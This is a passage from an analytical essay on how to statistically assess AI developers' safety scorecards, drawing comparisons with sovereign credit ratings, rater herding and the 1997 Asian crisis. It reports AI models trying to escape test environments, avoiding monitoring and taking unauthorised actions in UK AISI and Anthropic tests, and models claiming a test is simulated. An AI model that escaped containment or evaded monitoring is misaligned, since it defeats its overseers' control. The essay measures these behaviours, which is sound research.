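| 30% and 60% | 39 | 9 years | Less than 1 year |
| 10% and 20% | 196 | 44 years | 3 years |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 96 years | 6 years |
| 1% and 2% | 2,315 | 514 years | 33 years |

The same test is feasible for PRS Group's International Country Risk Guide (ICRG) because it covers 140 countries. Even if one group of countries has a crisis in 1% of years and the other in 2%, a researcher could tell the groups apart with 33 years of ratings, and the ICRG has existed for longer than that. S&P Global Ratings has 3,701 country-years of government ratings. A scorecard covering nine AI developers would need 411 years to collect as many developer-years.

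Four of nine companies confirmed incidents within a few months in 2026, so the yearly rate of such breaches may be closer to those in the first row. A very large difference between good and bad companies might then show up within a decade. But the rate will probably fall as companies fix their test environments. Scorecards are ultimately meant to assess the risk of much rarer events, such as a model helping to start an epidemic. If the yearly rate of such events were 1% for good companies and 2% for bad ones, a study would need about 70 of them to detect the difference, and nobody would want to wait for that many.

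Even if a rater covered all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, detecting the difference between 10% and 20% would take about 25 years. The real figure would be higher in every case, because the formula assumes that incidents are independent, and one mistake by a contractor with four clients can produce four incidents. The companies, their models and the scorecard's method would also change many times before the study was finished.

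### Near misses and incident rates

Because there are so few serious incidents, a researcher could count near misses, which are dangerous events that happened to do no harm. The malicious code in the UK AISI case was one. UK AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

Near misses are common. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in September, including attempts to avoid monitoring and to leave a test environment. Most were not known to have caused harm. With this many near misses, comparing companies statistically would no longer take decades.

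The counts also depend on how hard a company tries to make its models misbehave and how thoroughly it looks for misbehavior. Some of the episodes came from exercises designed to provoke it. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, but Anthropic had designed the tasks so that escaping was the only way to solve them. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 episodes, and a competitor that never ran the experiment would have none. Companies with more near misses may go on to have serious incidents more often, or less often if they learn from each near miss. Finding out would require records of serious incidents that nobody has yet.

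Dividing incidents by the number of runs removes some of this bias. This gives an exposure-adjusted rate, like crashes per mile driven in road safety statistics. Of the four companies, Anthropic has published the most useful figure for its own tests: 6 breaches in 141,006 runs, or 0.004%. In the UK AISI tests, however, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, about 5,000 times that rate.

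The two rates differ so much because the runs were so different. Anthropic counted runs in which it believed that a model could have obtained internet access. UK AISI opened the internet in every run and set a hard task, which some versions of the instructions wrongly made to seem unsolvable by permitted means. Rates from separate companies' own tests would have the same problem, so a fair comparison requires giving the same task to every model under the same conditions. The UK AISI tests came fairly close to this:

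| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to misbehave, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The clean record of the other five models is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the 44 runs were split equally among them, each model had about nine, and a model that misbehaves in 28% of runs would still complete nine runs without misbehaving about 5% of the time.

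More runs would solve that problem. The formula for companies also applies to runs, so about 200 runs of each model are enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of 20%. A well-equipped tester could probably complete them in weeks. Simulations would avoid the danger to outsiders, but a model might behave differently if it suspects it is in one. Anthropic is cautious about applying results from its own simulations to the real world for this reason. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated, because the models in their study often gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

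Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only part of what an insurer or regulator needs to know. For breaches like those in Irregular's tests, the expected number is roughly:

expected breaches = number of runs × chance that isolation fails × chance that the model then attacks

A standard test can estimate how likely a model is to attack, and the developer knows the number of runs. The chance that isolation fails depends on contractors, network settings and the people who check them. If one company's model is twice as likely to attack as a competitor's, but the company's test environments are one-tenth as likely to be connected to the internet by mistake, the company can expect one-fifth as many breaches for the same number of runs.

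## When raters copy one another

The *AI Safety Index*, SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Foundation Model Transparency Index all rank Anthropic above OpenAI, Google and Meta. An insurer who has read all four will probably trust that ranking more than one who has read a single scorecard. How much weight the agreement deserves depends on why the raters agree. They may all have observed the same real differences between the companies. They may have used the same sources, including one another's scores. Or they may be herding in the strict sense, which means moving toward one another's scores instead of using their own evidence because they fear being wrong alone.

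### How many opinions there really are

Averaging removes less of the error when raters share their mistakes. For *n* raters whose errors all have the variance σ², and where the errors of any two raters have the correlation *r*:

variance of the average error = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

An average of *k* fully independent raters would have a variance of σ² / k. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the number of independent raters that the group is worth:

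effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Seven raters with *r* = 0.5 are worth 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5), or 1.75 independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | 3 raters | 7 raters | 31 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 31.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number can never exceed 1 / r, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand raters are worth less than two.

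In this formula, *r* is the correlation between the raters' errors, not their scores. Two raters who both call Switzerland safe and Sudan dangerous have similar scores without sharing any mistake. Calculating *r* requires knowing the right answers, and nobody knows them for the safety of AI developers. Readers can't even calculate the correlation between the scores of the *AI Safety Index*'s seven reviewers, because their individual grades are confidential.

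### The fear of being wrong alone

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) explained why a sensible professional might ignore good evidence and copy a colleague. They wrote about managers choosing investments, but the argument applies equally well to raters.

Suppose that half of all raters are skilled, and that raters don't know whether they are. A skilled rater's evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, while an unskilled rater's evidence is no better than a coin toss. Two skilled raters always see the same evidence, so they are right or wrong together. Crisis and calm are equally likely. Rater A publishes first and rater B second, and clients then use both ratings and the outcome to judge whether B is skilled. If the clients assume that both raters have reported their own evidence honestly, they will reach these estimates:

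| | B was right | B was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **B agreed with A** | 65% | 46% |
| **B disagreed with A** | 53% | 13% |

The clients started out 50% confident that B was skilled. A mistake that B shares with A lowers that confidence by only four points, because two skilled raters would have made the same mistake. If B makes a mistake alone, it looks like incompetence, and the clients' confidence falls by 37 points.

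Now suppose A has published a "safe" rating and B's evidence points to a crisis. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so B considers crisis and calm equally likely. Clients will on average put B's chance of being skilled at 33% if B publishes a warning and 56% if B copies A. So B copies A, and the clients never learn about B's evidence. Once they realise that B would have copied A whatever the evidence showed, they can learn nothing from the agreement.

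The argument holds only if skilled raters make the same mistakes. If their evidence were independent, clients would judge B only on whether B was right, so B would gain nothing extra by agreeing with A. Raters who work from the same public documents are fairly close to the case Scharfstein and Stein had in mind.

### Leaders and followers among credit agencies

Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2010), in *Leads and Lags in Sovereign Credit Ratings*, studied which of five agencies changed its ratings first. After one agency downgraded a government, the others became much more likely to downgrade it and much less likely to upgrade it. The reverse was true after an upgrade. Standard and Poor's depended least on the other agencies' decisions, and Moody's tended to be the first to upgrade. The Japanese agencies usually followed the larger ones, although they sometimes downgraded before Moody's did.

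Herding would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if agencies react to the same news at different speeds. If a country's reserves collapse, one agency may act within days and another only at its next committee meeting. A follower may also copy without fearing for its reputation, because a well-informed competitor's downgrade is evidence that something is wrong. Copying may then make the follower's rating more accurate, but a lender who reads both ratings still has fewer than two independent opinions.

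A test for herding has to distinguish copying from agreement that comes from shared information. *Who Herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) presents one for stock analysts. An honest analyst's forecast of a company's profit should turn out too low about half the time, whether it is above or below the consensus. An analyst who herds moves every forecast toward the consensus, so a forecast above the consensus will turn out too low more than half the time. *Who Herds?* found the opposite pattern, with analysts exaggerating their differences from the consensus, perhaps to get clients' attention. The test is difficult to use on sovereign ratings because a default either happens or doesn't, and the agencies don't publish a probability to compare it with.

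Cantor and Packer, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found in *Sovereign Credit Ratings* (1995) that Moody's and Standard and Poor's often gave the same government different grades, especially if it was a risky borrower. This is evidence against strong herding, because agencies afraid of standing alone would have closed those gaps. It is compatible with the 95% rank correlation that Erb and colleagues measured in the same year, since two agencies can differ by a step on many governments and still rank them in nearly the same order. However, differing by one step carries little risk for an agency, and one that privately expected a default would need to go much further.

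### Raters as sources for other raters

Country raters also use one another's scores openly. Rao lists five commercial raters among the sources of the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators: PRS Group, the Economist Intelligence Unit, IHS Global Insight, iJet, and Political and Economic Risk Consultancy. The Bank uses each of them in more than one of its six indicators, and the indicator for political stability often draws on most of them. An investor who checks PRS Group's rating against that indicator is partly comparing PRS Group with itself. The same problem arises when an investor checks a credit rating against Euromoney's country score, which is partly based on credit ratings.

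The World Bank's method makes copying more harmful. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, 2010) explains that the method gives more weight to sources that agree closely with the others. Close agreement is a sign of accuracy if the sources' errors are independent, as the method assumes. But if several firms had copied one another, the method would treat them as unusually accurate and give them more weight. The published margins of error would also be too small. If the sources' errors had a correlation of 0.5, even a country covered by all 31 sources would have the equivalent of about two independent opinions.

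### When raters disagree too much

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance have the opposite problem. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters and found that correlations between their scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, so one rater could score a company as a leader while another scored it as mediocre.

"Aggregate Confusion", a study of ESG ratings, divided the disagreement between raters into three parts. Differences in measurement, where raters judged the same topic using different indicators, accounted for 56%. Differences in scope, where one rater included a topic that another left out, accounted for 38%. Different weights accounted for only 6%, so raters who agreed on the weights would still have disagreed almost as much.

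Low agreement doesn't mean that each rater has found something valuable, since some may be wrong. Others may be right about different things, in which case an average of their scores has no clear meaning. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that a rater who scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. They called this a rater effect, and one explanation is that an analyst's general impression of a company influences every score.

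The same effect could be present in the *AI Safety Index*. In July 2026, Anthropic's letter grade was at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains, and reviewers could grade more than one domain. Anthropic may really be at least as good in every domain, or reviewers who admired its research may have graded its governance more generously.

### How closely AI scorecards agree

To compare two scorecards, a reader can rank the companies that appear in both and calculate Spearman's rank correlation, where *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies:

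rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

A correlation of 1 means an identical order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 and the study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI have five companies in common. Both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last, but the Index places Google DeepMind third and Meta fourth, while the SaferAI study puts Meta ahead by one percentage point. Those two companies each differ by one rank (*d* = 1), so the correlation is 1 − 12 / 120, or 0.90.

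The table gives the same calculation for other pairs, using the transparency scores from Wan and colleagues. The last column gives the chance of a correlation at least that high if the two rankings were unrelated.

| Scorecards compared | Shared companies | Rank correlation | Chance if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (July 2026) and SaferAI | 5 | 0.90 | 4% |
| AI Safety Index (July or December 2025) and SaferAI | 5 | 0.70 | 12% |
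| AI Safety Index (July 2026) and Transparency Index | 8 | 0.79 | 1–2% |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 6 | 0.54 | 15% |
| AI Safety Index (July 2025) and AI Lab Watch | 4 | 0.80 | 17% |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 4 | 0.40 | 38% |

All the correlations are positive, but with so few companies most of them could easily be due to chance. With five companies, swapping one pair of neighbours in two otherwise identical rankings lowers the correlation by 0.10. The difference between 0.70 and 0.90 in the first two rows is entirely due to Meta and xAI changing places in the Index.

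The scorecards agree more about the top and bottom of the list than about the middle. The *AI Safety Index* and SaferAI put OpenAI second among the companies they share, while AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index put Google second. Of the eight companies that both the Transparency Index and the *AI Safety Index* cover, DeepSeek has the largest difference in rank, at fourth for transparency and seventh for safety. Both ranks could be right, since openness and safety are different. The scorecards also don't all put the same company first. Wang and colleagues, who checked the White House commitments, gave OpenAI the highest score.

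### What AI scorecards share

The raters rely on many of the same public documents. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both use safety frameworks, and the Institute also uses model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and test results. The outside tests it uses include two safety benchmarks from the Stanford centre that produces the Transparency Index. If a developer exaggerates in a model card how thorough a test was, every rater who relies on the card may make the same mistake.

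The raters also use one another's work. For the July 2025 edition of its Index, the Future of Life Institute based the safety frameworks domain, one of six, on SaferAI's assessment. The institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) gives the percentages for each criterion, such as 75% for Anthropic and 0% for the other four companies on having an executive risk officer with enough resources. The institute also took the list of safety research for another domain from AI Lab Watch.

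Soon afterwards, the Future of Life Institute wrote in its newsletter that SaferAI's new ratings were "similar to the findings from our new AI Safety Index". Readers could have taken the similarity as independent confirmation, but the Index already included SaferAI's work.

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had handed all the scoring to its own reviewers, though it still used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The reviewers' ranking differed from SaferAI's, and they graded Google DeepMind's framework above Meta's.

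This shared evidence doesn't explain why the two scorecards agree so closely. If the safety frameworks domain is left out and the other five letter grades are averaged, the five companies that both scorecards rate stay in the same order, so the correlation is still 0.90. The July 2025 edition, which imported SaferAI's assessment, matched SaferAI's ratings less closely.

The companies' willingness to cooperate may be a more important shared input. The five companies that answered the institute's survey in 2026 also have the five highest overall scores. If answering had nothing to do with the score, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. Answering earns credit in itself and gives reviewers more to reward. More careful companies may also be more willing to answer.

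The Transparency Index has a similar pattern. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports on their own models and six for which the index's team prepared the reports. The first group averaged 54% and the second 25%. Some of that gap is the difference in transparency that the index is meant to measure. But if cooperating with raters improves a company's safety grades without making it any safer, every scorecard that depends on its cooperation will overrate it.

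The reviewers overlap less than the sources. None of the six people who wrote SaferAI's study sat on the Index's panel in July 2025 or July 2026. The panel changes slowly, and four of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also graded companies a year earlier. The two editions rank the seven companies they share in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.89, but the later ranking isn't a fresh opinion because the panels overlap. Ideas also pass between the people who write standards and the people who grade companies. Jessica Newman, a reviewer in 2025, co-wrote the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025).

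### Herding or shared inputs

The evidence shows that AI raters share inputs and that one of them openly reused another's assessment in 2025, but it does not show herding. Stelling and colleagues drew attention to their disagreement with the other scorecards about Meta and Google DeepMind. A rater afraid of standing alone would have been more likely to hide the difference or adjust the scores. SaferAI has also narrowed its evidence since 2024, when it still considered model cards and research papers, so it now shares fewer sources with the other raters.

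One change does look like herding. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the order in the *AI Safety Index* moved closer to SaferAI's, as Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But the Future of Life Institute had new evidence about both companies. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework. For the first time, xAI had not returned the survey, and the reviewers had criticised it over sexual images made with Grok. Alsakka and ap Gwilym could look for patterns in many rating changes by five agencies, but the *AI Safety Index* has had only four editions, which give too few changes to separate copying from a common response to news.

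Raters of AI companies may nevertheless have a stronger motive to herd than credit agencies do. In the example of raters A and B, suppose that clients never learn whether a crisis occurred. They would then put B's chance of being skilled at 60% if B had agreed with A and 33% if B had not, because agreement is the only thing they can judge B by. A new scorecard that ranked Mistral first and Anthropic last would probably strike most readers as a bad one, and its maker would have no record of correct forecasts to defend it with.

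Raters who share sources can make the same errors even if they don't copy one another. In June 2026, no one could have learned from a safety framework or a model card that some of the leading developers' hacking tests were connected to the internet by mistake. The correlation between the raters' errors on that risk was close to 1, so a reader learned little more from four scorecards than from one.

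## Ratings that fall late and deepen a crisis

Raters who miss the same crisis tend to correct their ratings at the same time, and the correction can do further damage. After a sharp downgrade, lenders charge a government more interest, which weakens its finances and justifies another downgrade. Economists call ratings procyclical if they are generous in good times and harsh in bad ones, and so amplify both.

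How much harm this loop does depends on how strongly each turn feeds the next. Suppose that every notch of downgrade (one step on the scale, such as from A to A-) raises interest costs enough to justify *k* further notches. An initial downgrade of *d* notches then grows to:

total downgrade = d + dk + dk² + … = d / (1 − k)

A three-notch downgrade ends up as four notches if *k* is 0.25 and as twelve if *k* is 0.75, enough to take a government from A to CCC. If *k* is 1 or more, the downgrades continue until the government defaults or someone rescues it. Much of the argument about the Asian crisis of 1997 is about how large *k* was.

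### Thailand and South Korea in 1997

Moody's uses different letters for the same scale. Its lowest investment grade, Baa3, corresponds to BBB- at Standard and Poor's, and its highest speculative grade, Ba1, corresponds to BB+.

| 1997 | Thailand | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| April | Moody's: A2 to A3 (April 8) | |
| July | The currency collapses | |
| September | Standard and Poor's: A to A- (September 3) | |
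| October | Moody's: to Baa1. Standard and Poor's: to BBB | Standard and Poor's: AA- to A+ (October 24) |
| November | Moody's: to Baa3 | Standard and Poor's: to A- (November 25). Moody's: A1 to A3 |
| December | Moody's: to Ba1 | Standard and Poor's: to BBB- (December 1), then to speculative grade (December 22). Moody's: to Ba1 |

Moody's gave one mild warning about Thailand in April. Every other downgrade in the table came after the crisis had begun. Standard and Poor's cut South Korea's rating by at least seven notches in two months, from a grade only three notches below AAA.

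In *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies*, Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz (1999) argued that the agencies were first too generous and then too harsh. They converted Moody's grades into numbers, with 100 for Aaa and five points less for each notch below it. Using data on 17 countries from 1989 to 1998, they estimated how these numbers depended on economic growth, inflation, the budget, the current account, foreign debt and a few other variables. They could then compare each country's actual rating with the one its economic data predicted.

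Before the crisis, South Korea's rating was about ten points (two notches) higher than Ferri and colleagues' model predicted, and Thailand's was five to ten points higher. By the end of 1997, both ratings had fallen to 50 points (Ba1), which is below investment grade. The model never predicted a rating that low for either country. The results were similar when the researchers replaced total foreign debt with short-term debt relative to reserves, a measure the agencies had said they would watch more closely.

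However, the model explained only about 30% of the variation in ratings, compared with more than 90% in an earlier, similar study, so a gap of a notch or two may come from an error in the model rather than in the agency's rating. The researchers also used each country's lowest rating of the year. For 1997, they therefore compared a rating from the worst weeks of December with economic figures that mostly describe a much better year.

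The agencies had also learned things that such figures don't contain and that a lender would want a rating to reflect. Moody's said it had reacted to news about how many dollars Thailand's central bank had promised to deliver in future, and to the discovery that South Korea's central bank had placed reserves with Korean banks abroad, where it could not readily use them.

In 1998, the predicted ratings fell toward the actual ones. Ferri and colleagues suspected that the downgrades had been self-fulfilling, damaging the economies until the lower ratings were justified. But the same pattern would have appeared if the agencies had correctly foreseen the economic decline.

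### Whether the downgrades made the crisis worse

Mora re-examined the case against the rating agencies. According to *Emerging Market Instability* (Kaminsky and Schmukler, 2002), Mora accepted in an early version of the study that ratings were procyclical, but doubted that the downgrades had made borrowing more expensive or credit scarcer. The published version, *Sovereign credit ratings* (2006), concluded that ratings were, if anything, sticky, meaning that they moved too little. They had been too high before the crisis and about right during it. *State dependence and stickiness of sovereign credit ratings* (2016) also found stickiness in Moody's ratings, using a different statistical method.

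The stickiness of ratings shows that the agencies did not overreact, but they may still have acted too late. A rating that stays too high for years has to be cut further, and the cut comes when the government is least able to absorb it.

*The Role of Rating Agencies in Financial Crises*, a study from an economic research institute in Halle, Germany, defends the agencies on timing. In most of the countries it examined, the downgrades came very shortly before the crisis ended, and some came after recovery had begun, so they could hardly have accelerated the crisis. This is a good argument about the market panic but a weaker one about the recession that followed. South Korea's economy shrank in 1998, and the downgrades could still have made that worse by keeping credit expensive.

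Kräussl (2003), in *Sovereign Credit Ratings and Their Impact on Recent Financial Crises*, tried to separate the effect of ratings from other influences. The study used monthly data from 20 countries to estimate how ratings, bond spreads (the extra interest a government pays compared with the United States) and reserves minus short-term debt each depended on past values of all three. Kräussl treated any rating change that the past values didn't predict as a surprise, then traced the effects of these surprises.

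The effect was large in Mexico's crisis of 1994–95. In March 1995, the spread on Mexico's bonds reached 19.1 percentage points, compared with the model's forecast of 7.3. Kräussl attributed 6.8 points to the downgrade, although Standard and Poor's had lowered Mexico's grade by only one notch. In South Korea, the much larger downgrades had little effect on reserves minus short-term debt. Kräussl concluded that a sharp downgrade can help end a crisis, while a cautious, gradual one can deepen it.

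That conclusion rests on two countries and two measurements, interest for Mexico and reserves for South Korea. The Mexican figure may also be too high. If bad news reached the agencies and the bond market in the same month, the model would count the market's reaction to the news as an effect of the downgrade.

Kaminsky and Schmukler used daily prices instead, which make the order of events easier to see. They studied 244 changes in ratings or outlooks (an agency's notice of the likely direction of the next change) in 16 emerging markets between 1990 and 2000. A downgrade widened the country's bond spread by about 2.1% on average, roughly the size of an ordinary day's movement. A spread of five percentage points would become about 5.1.

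The effect was almost twice as large in crises (2.8%) as in calmer periods (1.5%). In crises, a country's spread also widened about as much when another country in its region was downgraded as when it was downgraded itself. In calm periods, the other country's downgrade had no measurable effect. Spreads had already risen by as much as 7% in the ten days before a downgrade. Either the agencies were following the market or investors had expected the downgrade, and Kaminsky and Schmukler could not rule out the second explanation.

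This evidence shows that the agencies were late, but not that they caused much of the collapse. The feedback was probably modest in normal times and stronger in a panic. *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2016) is consistent with this. It models a government that has to keep replacing short-term loans, so each lender worries about whether the others will stay. In the model, having a rating agency makes default more likely when the risk is already high and less likely when it is low.

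### Rating triggers

Lenders can ignore a downgrade they disagree with unless a rating trigger applies. A rating trigger is a rule or contract under which a change of rating automatically has consequences. Most triggers are set at the boundary between investment grade and speculative grade. Regulations forbid some pension funds and insurers from holding bonds below that boundary, or require them to set aside more capital if they do.

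Moody's figures for October 1994, which Ferri and colleagues cite, show how much the investment-grade boundary mattered. The nine notches from Aaa down to Baa3 added about one percentage point to a bond's yield, and the next two, from Baa3 to Ba2, added another. The boundary mattered even more in a panic. In early 1997, the three notches from Baa2 to Ba2 accounted for about a quarter of the difference in spreads between Aaa and B3, which are 15 notches apart. By the end of the year, they accounted for almost 60%.

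Triggers also spread the damage beyond the government. Agencies have often refused to rate a company above its country, so a downgrade of the government could lower the ratings of sound banks and exporters too. Kaminsky and Schmukler note that a bank with a speculative grade finds it expensive to issue letters of credit, the guarantees that exporters and importers need for trade. An exporter might then lose orders because of a grade that had nothing to do with its own business.

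Downgrades can take effect faster through private contracts than through regulations. In September 2008, downgrades of the American insurer AIG obliged it to give its trading partners billions of dollars in extra collateral when it had almost no cash left, and the government had to rescue it.

The loop doesn't require a country to lose its investment-grade rating. Mexico was already below investment grade before its crisis, so its downgrade didn't trigger the forced sales that follow such a loss, yet Kräussl found a larger effect there than in South Korea.

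### Why a rater waits and then overreacts

A rater who knows that a downgrade will do harm has a decent reason to hesitate. Investors also complain about ratings that change often, because a fund forced to sell a bond after a downgrade can't cheaply buy it back if the agency reverses the downgrade.

Ferri and colleagues thought that rating agencies later became harsh because they were concerned for their reputations. In a boom, an agency's reputation is high, so it can be lenient. After a blatant mistake, it needs to look strict. Investors may also remember large losses better than missed profits, which would make it safer for an agency to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

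Because a downgrade can itself make default more likely, a rater may be tempted to grade harshly. Suppose an agency thinks that a government has a 40% chance of default if its grade stays the same and a 70% chance after a downgrade. Leaving the grade alone would look wrong 40% of the time, when the government defaults, while downgrading would look wrong only 30% of the time, when it doesn't. If downgrades had no effect on defaults, a downgrade would look wrong 60% of the time and the agency would do better to leave the grade alone. The agency would therefore score better on a test that compares grades with outcomes by issuing a downgrade that makes default more likely.

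African governments are now making much the same complaint as Asian governments did in 1997, and they also say that the three big agencies know too little about their economies. *Dancing to their tune*, an advocacy paper, makes the argument for poorer countries in general. It links ratings to borrowing costs and debt payments during debt restructurings, climate-related disasters and cuts in public spending, and describes ratings as judgements that themselves have financial consequences.

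Ghana's case shows that such complaints are hard to settle. The government protested when Moody's downgraded Ghana in February 2022, and that December it stopped paying most of its foreign debt. Moody's could point to the default as evidence that the downgrade was right, but Ghana could argue that the downgrade had helped shut it out of the bond market.

The African Union has backed the creation of an African Credit Rating Agency, which might have better local information. It can weaken the loop only if lenders and regulators use its grades, since a fund whose rules name Moody's would still have to sell after a Moody's downgrade. The new agency would also have a reputation to protect. If it rated a struggling government higher than its competitors did and the government then defaulted, it would face the same pressure to be strict that Ferri and colleagues described.

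### What a bad safety grade costs an AI developer

The loop could affect AI developers only if a bad safety grade first cost them money. There is no public evidence that a safety scorecard has changed the interest rate on a developer's debt, the price of its insurance or a government's decision to buy from it.

Moody's and Standard and Poor's rate the debt of some large AI developers, including Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. But safety affects those ratings only if a failure becomes expensive enough to threaten repayment. The reviewers for the July 2026 *AI Safety Index* mentioned a jury finding against Meta over harm to children, but the $375 million involved is less than Meta's average daily revenue. An AI developer can therefore have an excellent credit rating even if its safety grade is a D+.

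Insurers could, in principle, charge a company with a D more than one with a C+, but they would need reason to think that the grades predict claims, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that they don't. Business customers may care a little more about the grades. eWEEK told its readers that weak safety scores raise questions about the risk of relying on a supplier, but a customer can ask those questions and still sign the contract.

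In the clearest example from public procurement, a company lost money over a practice that may have helped its grade, rather than over a low grade. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Reviewers praised its firm limits on such uses.

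Regulators, too, have acted without relying on grades. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds, within days of the model's release. Anthropic had the highest grade in every edition of the index published by then. New York and Illinois have joined California in requiring safety frameworks, and Illinois also requires independent audits, but compliance with these laws depends on what a company writes and does, not on how an outside rater scores it.

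Recruitment is the most plausible channel, because skilled researchers can choose where they work and many of them care about safety. Nolan (2026) reported in July, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that employees of the four companies had asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI development, but nothing connects their request to a scorecard. Tegmark told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. That may be true, but Tegmark heads the organisation that runs the survey.

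In the formula at the start, *k* is now close to zero for an AI scorecard, and it isn't clear that it would be positive if grades began to matter. A government that pays more interest has weaker finances, which are what the agency grades. But an AI developer that lost customers over a bad grade might cut its safety team to save money or expand it to win the customers back.

A late and excessive downgrade is still possible. The Future of Life Institute gave its four best grades to the companies that then confirmed breaches, so it has the same motive to overcorrect that Ferri and colleagues attributed to the credit agencies of 1997. If its next edition is much harsher, readers will struggle to tell whether the companies got worse or the rater was making up for July. But as long as no rule or contract depends on the grade, an excessive downgrade will do little harm beyond bad publicity.

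### When standards slip in good times

Procyclical ratings are also too generous in a boom, which is the more immediate concern for AI. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to specified danger levels. Reviewers said these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

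Anthropic made the most visible change. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this requirement with a list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do and a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

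Under the new policy, Anthropic may partly justify going ahead with a model by comparing its abilities and safeguards with those of competitors. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must both explicitly approve.

OpenAI's clause is older, dating from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It allows the company to adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other developers' models already pose, provided that it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its safeguards remain stronger than the others'. Safety frameworks had therefore begun to soften more than a year before the July 2026 report. Reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid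 on its own commitments.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for its change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest measures were probably impossible for one company alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose. In place of hard commitments, it now publishes goals and grades its own progress towards them.

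Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats a blunter reason that an Anthropic executive gave TIME, which was that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

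These reasons deserve some weight. A careful company that stops while careless ones continue may achieve very little, and a promise that nobody could keep offers little protection. But every developer can make the same argument. If each of ten companies adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, each can truthfully say that nine-tenths of the danger would remain if it stopped. If all ten continue for that reason, the chance stays at about 10%.

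A good scorecard should have recorded this slide as it happened. The table shows the four companies' overall scores in three editions of the index, starting with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), and their grades for safety frameworks in the two most recent editions. The December grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
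|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |

Anthropic's and Meta's safety framework grades rose in the same edition that criticised both companies for weakening their pledges. Only Google DeepMind's grade fell. Anthropic's overall score changed by 0.01.

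This has innocent explanations. New laws had led companies to publish longer frameworks with more detail about which risks they look for and who makes decisions, and reviewers gave credit for that. None of the domain's four indicators specifically measures whether a company has kept its earlier promises, so other improvements can offset a withdrawn pledge in the average.

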